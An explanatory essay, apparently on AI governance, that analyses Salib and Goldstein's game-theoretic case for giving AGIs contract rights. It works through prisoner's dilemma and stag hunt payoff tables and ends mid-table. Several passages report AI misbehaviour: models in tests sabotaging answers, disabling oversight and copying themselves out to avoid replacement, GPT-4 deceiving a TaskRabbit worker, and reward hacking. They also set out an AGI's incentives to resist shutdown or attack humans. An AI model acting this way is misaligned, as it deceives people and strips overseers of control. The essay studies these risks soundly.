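# Human–AI conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, and contract rights as a way out

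## The question and the game theory it uses

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is at least as capable as humans at most valuable work and can pursue long-term plans by itself. An AGI is misaligned if it pursues goals that humans do not want pursued. Humans and a misaligned AGI can come into conflict even if the AGI is not conscious and wishes no one harm, because they need some of the same resources. Humans also have reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned AGI, and it cannot reach its goals if it is switched off.

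People with incompatible aims deal with one another every day without violence, largely through bargains that courts will enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that such bargains could also stop humans and a misaligned AGI from attacking each other. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property and has no rights or duties. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm, all of which corporations already have.

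Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. They don't propose a peace treaty, because they accept that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They claim that the prospect of a great many ordinary exchanges would make peace worth more to each side than victory. Whether that is right depends on how each side ranks a few possible outcomes, and game theory is the usual tool for setting out such rankings.

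### Reading a payoff table

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. In the simplest case, two players each have two moves, which makes four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives a small example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would most like to have both caps, and would rather have either one than none. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

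| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rows are Bill's moves and the columns are Rose's. In each cell the first number is Bill's payoff and the second is Rose's. In the bottom-left cell, for instance, Bill has kept his own cap and received Rose's, so his payoff is 1 + 2 = 3, while Rose has nothing.

Each column fixes Rose's move, so Bill can find his best move by comparing the two cells in each column. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better in both cases, so it is his dominant strategy, meaning the move that is best for a player whatever the other player does. Bill doesn't even need to know how Rose values caps. Rose faces the same choice, so she keeps too. Each ends up with 1, although each would have got 2 by swapping.

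A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players keeping their caps is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to giving would drop from 1 to 0. The swap is not, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by keeping the cap. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and here it has the lowest combined payoff of the four outcomes.

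In a single round without chance, any four numbers in the same order would lead Bill and Rose to the same outcome. When the players meet repeatedly, or are unsure what the other will do, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

### Four games

In a model of conflict the two moves are to attack and to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein define an attack broadly, as any move meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals. On the human side this includes shutdown, retraining and total control. Four letters stand for the payoffs that a player can receive:

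- T (temptation): attacking an opponent who stays peaceful
- R (reward): mutual peace
- P (punishment): mutual attack
- S (the "sucker" payoff): staying peaceful while the opponent attacks

If keeping the cap counts as the hostile move, Bill and Rose rank these outcomes T, R, P, S from best to worst. That ranking defines the prisoner's dilemma. A player with this ranking would rather attack a peaceful opponent than leave it alone (T over R), would rather have peace than war (R over P), and would rather fight back than be attacked without fighting (P over S). Reversing any one of these three preferences produces a different game.

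| Game | Best to worst | Best reply to peace | Best reply to attack | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Attack | Attack | Mutual attack |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Peace | Attack | Mutual peace, or mutual attack |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Attack | Peace | One side attacks and the other yields |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Attack | Attack | Mutual attack |

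(The last column lists the Nash equilibria in which each player settles on one move for certain.)

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who hold their positions together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that each will hold his position only if he expects the others to hold theirs. A hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts a third member of the party. Voicing the worry makes matters worse because it gives the others a reason to doubt him. Game theorists also call this an assurance game because cooperation depends on the hunters' confidence in one another.

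In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and a crash is the worst result for both. The textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent asked to help with refreshments for a school party. The parent would most like somebody else to do it, would next prefer to share the work, and would rather do everything than have no party. In both cases, each player hopes the other will give way, but will give way if the other doesn't.

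In deadlock, both players prefer mutual attack to mutual peace, so they attack each other and don't regret it. A bargain could help only by improving the terms of peace.

These games can be hard to tell apart in practice, and a 1903 British army memorandum that Jervis quotes helps show why. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The memorandum conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. So Britain apparently preferred mutual restraint to a race, which rules out deadlock. Whether it faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag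 hunt depends on whether it valued building alone more than mutual restraint, a comparison the memorandum left out.

How to prevent conflict depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, it may be enough to convince each side that the other will stay peaceful. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance doesn't help and may do harm, because a player who is certain the other will stay peaceful still does best by attacking. Preventing conflict then requires changing the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model the present relation between humans and AGIs as a prisoner's dilemma, though they acknowledge that it could also be modeled as a stag hunt or as chicken.

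### Repetition and courts

David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together. But the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he offers none, and both lose their crops for "want of mutual confidence and security". Real farmers do help each other, partly because they will still be neighbours next year and partly because they can sometimes sue a neighbour who breaks an agreement.

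Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate. Suppose Bill and Rose have new caps to swap every week, and each plans to keep swapping until the other cheats, and then never to swap again. If Bill cheats, he gains 1 this week, getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later week, getting 1 instead of 2. The losses soon exceed the gain if Bill expects to keep meeting Rose and cares enough about later weeks. Game theorists call this influence of expected later dealings on present behaviour the shadow of the future.

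The series must have no known last round. If both players know that week ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in week ten. Both can foresee this, so they know that good behaviour in week nine won't be rewarded, and they cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first, but it can't begin unless the players know which round is last.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod did much to popularise this idea in the early 1980s. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly, with each program also facing a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was a very simple program called tit for tat, which cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. The eight programs that were never the first to cheat took the top eight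 places. Axelrod then ran a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first, and tit for tat won again.

*Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts how later work tempered the enthusiasm for tit for tat, which finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close copy of Axelrod's tournament held some twenty years later. If future rounds matter enough to the players, the repeated game has equilibria with every level of cooperation, from constant to none. Cheating in every round is an equilibrium because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Repetition therefore makes stable peace possible but doesn't rule out the bad outcome, which is why Jervis treats the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma as something close to a stag hunt.

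Cheating over caps also differs from an attack in Salib and Goldstein's sense, because Rose can retaliate the following week, while the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate at all. The restraint on the attacker must therefore come from the value of the future dealings it would give up and from the losses and risks of the attack itself.

A court can make even a single exchange safe. Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract to swap caps, and a court orders anyone who keeps a promised cap to pay the other person 2, which is what the cap is worth to them. If Rose gives her cap, Bill ends up with 2 by giving his. If he keeps it instead, he has caps worth 3 but owes 2, which leaves him with 1. If Rose keeps her cap, Bill gets 2 in damages by giving his, but has only 1 if he keeps it too, because their claims cancel out. Giving is now the dominant strategy, at least as long as legal costs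 are small.

Salib and Goldstein make the same change in a game between a buyer and a seller. Without a contract, a party who cheats an honest partner gets 5, and the partner gets 0. With an enforceable contract, each gets 2 in that case, while honest dealing still gives each party 3. A reliable court also brings about exchanges that would otherwise never have taken place, because traders who expect to be cheated do not bother to negotiate.

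All this requires an enforcer stronger than the parties. States have no such enforcer. Jervis and other scholars of international relations call this anarchy, and it explains how states that all want to keep things as they are can still arm and fight. Courts could plausibly settle a dispute between an AGI and its human trading partners over a delivery of computing power, but not a war between humans and AGIs. The proposal therefore needs courts to make each small exchange safe, and the expectation of many more exchanges to give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

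### Origins of the argument and its rivals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes used the dangers of a "state of nature", a violent condition outside the law, to justify government. Salib and Goldstein borrow the phrase for the present legal position of AI systems, although in this case a government exists and only the AIs lack its protection. Their discussion of attack draws more on Cold War thinking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how two sides that would rather not fight may each be driven to strike by the fear that the other will strike first. Jervis added that the pressure depends on how badly a surprise attack would hurt. A state that can survive one can wait and see, while a more vulnerable state may attack at the slightest provocation. Goldstein (2024) announced a draft of the article on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss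 AI risk, on 2 August 2024. Matthew Barnett (2024) shared it the next day, remarking that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance. In March 2025 Salib (2025) reported that the *Virginia Law Review* would publish the article, and it appeared there in 2026, in issue 4 of volume 112. Salib and Goldstein kept the central argument but worded it more cautiously. In the draft, they wrote that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in a prisoner's dilemma by default, and that trade "is why" interdependent countries fight less. In the published version, they wrote "will likely be trapped" and "may be why".

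Salib and Goldstein hold that present law gives humans and AIs reason to attack each other, and that enforceable contracts would make lasting peace worth more to both. A second camp relies on shared institutions, and expects AIs that own property under the same laws as humans to have their own reasons for upholding those laws. Bargaining theorists argue that because war is wasteful, both sides should usually prefer some peaceful settlement. They trace war to hidden information and shifts in power, which keep the parties from reaching a settlement or sticking to it. Sceptics reply that contract rights would restrain an AI only while it needed or feared humans, and that a sufficiently strong AI would do neither.

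## The case that present law drives both sides to attack

According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI system could get into a serious conflict with humans only if it has goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and has at least moderate power. They expect near-future systems to meet all three conditions, because AI companies are competing to build systems that do valuable work over long periods without supervision. They argue that present law, which makes such a system its owner's property, gives each side reason to attack the other.

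### Which AI systems could fight humans

The expectation of conflicting goals comes mainly from how developers train AI systems. They can't write a goal directly into a modern system, so they reward it when it behaves as they want, but any pattern of rewards fits many different goals. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon hitting balloons instead of finishing the race. Even well-chosen rewards can instil the wrong goal, which may come to light only when circumstances change. Researchers trained another AI to collect apples in a simple game where shields protected it from monsters. When they moved it to a setting without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless.

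In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview, Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein assume only that the AI's goals and humans' goals do not fully overlap. Even then, almost any goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown or retraining. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, AI models learned that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. Some slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to outside servers. They did so when it served the objective they had in the test, so the tests are better evidence that models can resist than of how often they would.

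Strategic reasoning means anticipating others' decisions and planning around them. An AI that lacked this ability would not foresee that humans want to switch it off, so humans could probably do so easily. With the ability, it might first spread copies of itself across the internet. Existing systems already show some of this ability. CICERO, an AI built to play the board game Diplomacy, beats the average human player partly by making alliances and later breaking them. During safety testing, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was blind, to get help with a test meant to keep robots out. Neither example required planning over weeks or months, as a campaign against humanity presumably would.

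Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Moderate-power systems cover a wide range of abilities around human level. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control, but might lose an all-out conflict. Salib and Goldstein focus on this class because they think law can make little difference to the others. Salib gave Filan a related reason, that the prisoner's dilemma disappears at both extremes. A very weak AI can't retaliate when its owner switches it off, and a very strong one would rather fight than leave humans alone.

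### How capable current systems are

Salib and Goldstein place today's AI systems in the low-power class. Their example is GPT-4, a model from 2023 that its developer, OpenAI, could turn off instantly and has since retired. They add that AI systems can carry out plans only for tasks that take humans less than a day, citing measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon". A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people do. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12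 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If "a day" means a working day, the claim was already doubtful when the article came out.

It is more doubtful now, at least for software. In June METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In November it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every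 3.6 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time held up well, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If a 40-hour horizon were overestimated by that much, the true horizon would still be about 17 hours.

AI systems do much worse on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI systems. Faisal reports Naam's estimates that the systems could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI,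 and none met its standard for an employee. So "less than a day" is out of date for software tasks with checkable answers, but still holds by a wide margin for messier work that has to be done reliably.

A system is low-power if humans can still control it, and these measurements don't cover that. An AI that can finish a week's programming may be easy to switch off if it runs only on its owner's servers. But escaping control would take long-range planning, and a doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. If that pace continues and carries over to less tidy work, systems could stop being low-power sooner than the example of GPT-4 suggests.

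### What each side gains from attacking

An AI company wants all the value its AI can produce, and under present law it owns all of the AI's time and output. An employee can pursue expensive hobbies in the evenings and pay for them out of wages. An AI has no free time or wages, so anything it does towards its own goals uses the company's resources. At best, the company loses the work the AI could have done instead. At worst, the AI might manipulate its owners, or try to defect to a competitor in return for resources or a little freedom.

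So the company has an incentive to replace even a fairly useful system. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, which would be far more valuable. Salib told Filan that moving from 70% to 80% would also be worth a lot. Software companies already routinely retire older, buggier versions of their products. A company could instead retrain the AI, or control it so tightly that it worked only on the company's goals, but this would frustrate the AI's own goals almost as reliably as deletion.

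The company that owns an AI would benefit from a better system, but the public would bear most of the risk. If the AI resisted shutdown, much of society, including the government, would side with the company. An AI that planned to resist would foresee this, so it would have reason to act against anyone who might help the company, and possibly against all of humanity.

Salib and Goldstein's formal model leaves out this division between company and public because it treats humans as a single player. It also treats AIs as a single player, reasoning that many copies of one system with identical goals might act together. Treating humans as one player probably understates their readiness to attack. If a company's leaders effectively decide for everyone, they may shut down a misaligned AI even when humanity would do better to leave it alone.

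A misaligned AI has similar reasons to attack. Attacking would let it avoid being shut down and gain the resources that humans spend on projects of no use to it.

Each side also has reason to defeat the other permanently, because a partial victory would leave the other side able to regroup and strike back. An AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of humans. Humans who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that whoever attacks aims for total victory, though they acknowledge that this holds only if the losing side could mount a devastating counterattack.

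### The payoffs in the state of nature

In the model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. To ignore the other side is to pursue one's own goals and let it pursue its own. Salib described this to Filan as dividing a fixed stock of resources, with the AI perhaps getting Jupiter. The two sides don't trade. Salib and Goldstein assign the following payoffs, with the AI's first in each cell:

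| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1000 each, though each would get 3000 if neither attacked.

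The payoffs express four assumptions:

- Attacking can pay. The winner gets the resources that the loser would have used, so attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5000, against 3000 for peace.
- Attacking is costly. Weapons use up resources, fighting destroys some of what the attacker hoped to seize, and the victim may hit back. A one-sided attack leaves 5000 in total, where peace would have left 6000.
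- Offence has the advantage. Against an attacker, a side gets 1000 by attacking too, but 0 if it has to defend.
- Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack, and leaves only 2000 in total.

*AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) gives a short version of the argument, in which mutual fear escalates. Humans want to turn off a misaligned AI, so the AI prepares to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to turn it off. Each ends up attacking because it expects the other to. For this to be a prisoner's dilemma, each side must also expect to gain more from the other's resources than it would lose by fighting for them.

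A moderate-power AI is by definition one that might lose, so it would not obviously expect 5000 from attacking peaceful humans. The 5000 must therefore be an average that already allows for defeat. If instead a successful surprise attack brings 5000 and a failed one brings nothing, the AI would prefer attack to peace only if it thought its chance of success was above 60%. Below that, it would rather keep the peace with peaceful humans, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape, which is a good reason to prepare for it but not evidence that humans and AIs will face it.

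### Why threats of punishment fail

Salib and Goldstein argue that lawmakers can't deter a misaligned AI in the state of nature by prohibiting violence and punishing offenders, as states usually do, because the AI already expects humans to delete or reprogram it if they can. They compare this with the economist George Stigler's point that someone who already faces the death penalty has nothing further to fear from committing another crime.

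A legal penalty could do little to change the payoffs in the table. To make peace the AI's better reply to peaceful humans, it would have to cut the AI's payoff from a surprise attack from 5000 to below 3000. But if the attack succeeds, nobody is left to impose the penalty. If it fails, humans will shut the AI down whether or not this counts as legal punishment.

This reasoning is strongest when the AI is certain that humans will shut it down. An AI that thought it had a fair chance of being left alone would have something to lose, so a threat might make it more cautious. Salib and Goldstein accept that penalties could work once AIs own property and are free to pursue their goals, so they want to give AIs something worth keeping before threatening to take it away.

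### Rights against deletion and reprogramming

One candidate is a set of basic negative rights, which protect an AI from the worst treatment without freeing it to pursue its own goals. The law might forbid owners to delete an AI permanently, or to change its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them all the time. Scholars who worry that AIs may come to suffer have proposed similar rights, but Salib and Goldstein consider here only whether such rights would make humans safer.

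Their model of these rights changes the moves. Humans can either exploit the AI, making it work mostly for human goals, or ignore it as before. The AI can either attack or obey. The AI's payoff again comes first:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The important change is in the bottom-left cell, where, in the state of nature, an AI that didn't fight back got 0 and humans got 5000. The rights move 1500 of that from humans to the AI. An owner who may not delete an old model might still give nearly all of the model's computing power to a newer one, which would leave the old model badly off, but better off than if it were deleted.

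Humans now do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, since they get 1000 instead of 0 if it attacks and 3500 instead of 3000 if it obeys. Knowing this, the AI obeys, because it gets 1500 for obeying and 1000 for attacking. The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit and the AI to obey, and both sides do better than in the state of nature.

Oddly, this peace keeps humans safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by staying peaceful.

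Salib and Goldstein also show that this peace depends on the size of the prize for attacking a side that doesn't fight back. The rights must leave an obedient AI with more than the 1000 it could get by attacking, and humans with more than the 3000 they could get by ignoring the AI, so the prize must be more than 4000. With a prize of 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. But if the prize is 3999, the state of nature is still a prisoner's dilemma, and no transfer meets both requirements. They conclude that slightly different payoffs can leave basic negative rights with "no effect at all".

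That conclusion goes too far. Suppose the prize is 3999 and the rights transfer 1200 to an obedient AI, which leaves humans with 2799:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 3999, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1200, 2799 | 3000, 3000 |

No pair of fixed moves is stable. If humans exploit the AI, the AI prefers to obey. If the AI obeys, humans prefer to ignore it, because ignoring it gives them 3000 rather than 2799. If humans ignore the AI, it prefers to attack, and if it attacks, humans prefer to exploit it. Such a game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses its move at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its strategy.

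Let *p* be the probability that the AI attacks. Humans expect 1000*p* + 2799(1 − *p*) from exploiting the AI and 3000(1 − *p*) from ignoring it. The two are equal when *p* = 201/1201, or about 17%. By a similar calculation for the AI, humans exploit it about 83% of the time. On average the AI gets about 1500 and humans get about 2498. Without the rights, both sides would certainly attack, and each would get 1000.

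A smaller transfer would reduce the danger further. An AI that received 1001 would attack only about 0.2% of the time, but one that received 999 would always attack, and humans could only guess where the threshold lay. Cautious humans would tend to choose a larger transfer, which would raise the risk of attack. These percentages depend on invented payoffs, and a 17% chance of all-out attack would be alarming under any policy. Salib and Goldstein are right that no transfer produces a safe equilibrium when the prize is 3999, but the rights could still make conflict much less likely.

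They also object that AIs would have no reason to trust humans to honour the rights. Legislators could repeal them, and humans might grant them only to keep an AI quiet until they were ready to destroy it. Humans would also lose something each time they honoured the rights, since whatever the AI gains is value that its owner could otherwise have taken. More generous rights would therefore be more tempting to withdraw, and humans who expected AIs to become more powerful would have a further reason to strike early. An AI that foresaw this would attack first, and humans who foresaw the attack would do the same.

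How much the AI would need to trust humans depends on the payoffs. With the original prize of 5000, an obedient AI gets 1500 if humans honour its rights and 0 if they break their word and attack. If it attacks, it gets 1000 either way. Obeying has the higher expected payoff if the AI thinks the chance of betrayal is below one in three, so a promise it doesn't fully trust could still prevent conflict.

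Even a betrayal that is certain to come later doesn't always lead to an early war. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest modelling the problem as a series of rounds in which humans respect the rights, followed by a last round in the state of nature. With their payoffs, however, the AI would obey until the last round, because each round of obedience brings it 1500 and a fight brings 1000 whether it comes now or later. It would attack early only if waiting put it at a disadvantage, for instance because it couldn't predict the betrayal and might be caught unprepared. An AI that depended on its owner for electricity and computing power would have good reason to worry about being caught unprepared.

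## The case that enforceable contracts make peace pay

Rights against deletion move value from humans to AIs, so humans always have something to gain by withdrawing those rights. Salib and Goldstein instead look for rights that would make both sides richer, starting with the right to make contracts.

### A sale with and without a court

Suppose a seller has goods that a buyer wants. If they don't trade, each gets 1, the seller from keeping the goods and the buyer from keeping the money. If the buyer values the goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, each gets 3. The sale raises their combined payoff from 2 to 6, although nobody has produced anything new.

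Usually one of them has to go first. Once the goods arrive, the buyer does best by not paying, and once the money arrives, the seller does best by not delivering. Without a court the payoffs look like this, with the buyer's first in each cell:

| | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Buyer pays** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither side performs and each gets 1. Exchanging goods and money at the same moment solves the problem only for some deals. An inventor who needs computing power to design a vaccine has no vaccine to hand over when the computing power arrives.

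A contract lets each party agree beforehand to pay for breaking its word. If one of them does, the court awards the other "expectation damages", a sum meant to leave the victim as well off as if the deal had gone through. In a sale this is usually the agreed price. The lawsuit also costs something. The payoffs become:

| | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
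| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The 2s could arise if a buyer who keeps the goods without paying has 5 until the court takes the price of 3, while the seller recovers 3 but loses 1 in legal costs. If the seller delivers, the buyer now gets 3 by paying and 2 by not paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 2 by paying and then suing, and 1 by doing nothing. Paying is the buyer's dominant strategy, and delivering is the seller's.

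Because both parties can work this out in advance, they seldom need to go to court. They also have reason to prefer a strict court to a lax one, since a trader gets 3 where judges enforce contracts and 1 where cheating is easy. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts as a way to reduce misalignment, because each party now gains by doing something that also serves the other's goals. Neither party's goals have changed, and even a seller who cares nothing for the buyer has reason to deliver.

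### Which promises a court can enforce

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein extend the point to any promise not to destroy or capture the institutions that enforce contracts, even if the parties are sincere and the courts are fair.

When one side breaks a small bargain, the courts still exist to enforce it. An AI needs computing power whatever its goals are, and humans own all the computers. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI uses its skill at modelling proteins to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it may use as it likes. If the owners of the computers accept the vaccine and then refuse access, a judge can order them to provide it. Either side loses at most one vaccine or some computer time if the other cheats.

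Under present law, the AI can't make an enforceable contract, so its customers can refuse to pay. If they do pay, the AI's owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid any deal that doesn't benefit the owner, and can threaten to delete the AI if it disobeys. The AI might offer its owner a share, but the owner could go back on that deal too. Salib asked Filan to imagine Apple in the same position. It could not enforce its large contracts or complain if the people who held its bank passwords emptied its accounts. If someone threatened to burn down its headquarters unless it handed over 10,000 iPhones, it would have no legal remedy.

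Filan wondered whether reputation could serve the same purpose as law. Most people never sue over a small purchase because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost, but companies still deliver, partly because cheated customers complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but argued that it works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly. He gave the example of someone who buys a $6,000 home battery from an independent merchant on Amazon and relies both on the merchant's ratings and on being able to sue if the battery never arrives. In *Order Without Law*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes neighbours who settle disputes through informal norms, but Salib and Goldstein expect an economy with AGIs to be much larger and more impersonal. Reputation would also be less useful to an AI that is somebody's property, because it might persuade customers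 to pay the AI but would not stop the owner from taking the money.

### Trading instead of attacking

Courts can protect each trade, but only the trades still to come give the two sides a reason not to attack. Salib described the choice to Filan as one that both sides face every morning. They can go to war, or they can write some small contracts. They can fight the war only once, because afterwards there is nobody left to play with, but they can trade again the next day. Salib and Goldstein combine the two choices in one table. Here the AI is the buyer and its payoff comes first:

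| | Humans attack | Humans don't deliver | Humans deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI doesn't pay** | 0, 5000 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **AI pays** | 0, 5000 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

If they played only once, attacking would still be the dominant strategy. If the humans deliver, the AI gets 5000 by attacking and 3 by paying, and contract law doesn't change that comparison.

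Salib and Goldstein then let the game repeat. If neither side attacks, each collects its small payoff and both choose again. If either side attacks, the game ends and the totals in the table replace both sides' earlier earnings. A lone attacker therefore finishes with 5000, however much it had gained from trade.

Since courts enforce the contracts, each round of trade brings each side 3. After 1,666 rounds each has 4998, and the 1,667th round takes the total to 5001, which is more than an attack would have brought. At one round a day, that would take about four and a half years. The number depends entirely on the payoffs chosen, and if each round brought 30 instead of 3, trade would overtake attack after 167 rounds. If the two sides expect to go on trading for longer than this, the table reduces to:

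| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

With enforceable contracts, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but to attack if it expects an attack. As Salib and Goldstein point out, this is a stag hunt, in which lasting trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. The contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

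In the state of nature, the two sides could have a combined payoff of at most 6000, but long-run trade brings them more than 10,000. Some of the extra value comes from moving things to whoever has more use for them, such as computing power to the AI and vaccines to humans. After that, both sides can keep gaining by working for each other. Salib and Goldstein think these gains would also make humans honour contract rights more readily than rights against deletion. A customer who pays for a vaccine benefits from the deal and may want to trade again, while an owner who spares an unwanted AI gives something up.

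Salib gave Filan the example of the United States and Guatemala. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting serious military resistance, but it mostly prefers to buy Guatemalan coffee. Salib's explanation is that even an easy war costs something, while the coffee trade will probably continue. The United States also has other reasons for restraint, including its own politics and the likely reaction of other states, so the example is consistent with Salib's explanation but doesn't rule out others.

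The model is less consistent about peace without trade. In the state of nature, two sides that ignore each other get a single total of 3000 each, however long the peace lasts. In the combined game, two sides that never perform a contract get 1 each in every round, so after 5,001 rounds each has more than the 5000 it would get by attacking. By that accounting, a long enough peace would beat attack even without contracts, and contracts make this happen sooner, at round 1,667. This is still a substantial benefit if the players care less about distant rounds than near ones, but it is smaller than the contrast between the two tables suggests.

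The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5000, no matter how rich trade has made the other side. Attacking a richer side would presumably yield more, so to preserve peace, the gains from future trade would have to stay larger than a growing payoff from attacking.

### The three-round version

Salib and Goldstein work through the reasoning in an appendix, with payoffs small enough for trade to win in three rounds. In each round a player can end the game by attacking, default on that round's contract, or perform it. The payoffs are:

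- If one side ends the game alone, it finishes with 10 and the other side with 0.
- If both end it together, each finishes with 2.
- If both perform, each adds 4 to its total.
- If both default, each adds 1.
- If only one defaults, it adds 2 and the other side adds 3.

Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, more than the 10 a side gets by attacking and ending the game. Mutual default would bring only 3, so peace without trade pays less than attacking here.

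Salib and Goldstein work out what the players will do by starting with the last round and working backwards. Suppose both sides performed in the first two rounds, so each has 8. If the other side performs again, a player's best reply is to perform too, because that brings their total to 12, while defaulting or ending the game brings it to only 10.

Knowing this, the players can judge what a default in the first round would cost. If one side defaults and both perform from then on, one finishes with 10 and the other with 11. If both default, each has 1, and two rounds of trade could bring that only to 9. Ending the game alone would bring 10, so each side would rather end it than carry on trading. Both end it and finish with 2. The first-round choice therefore comes down to this table, which is symmetrical between the two players:

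| | End | Default | Perform |
|---|---|---|---|
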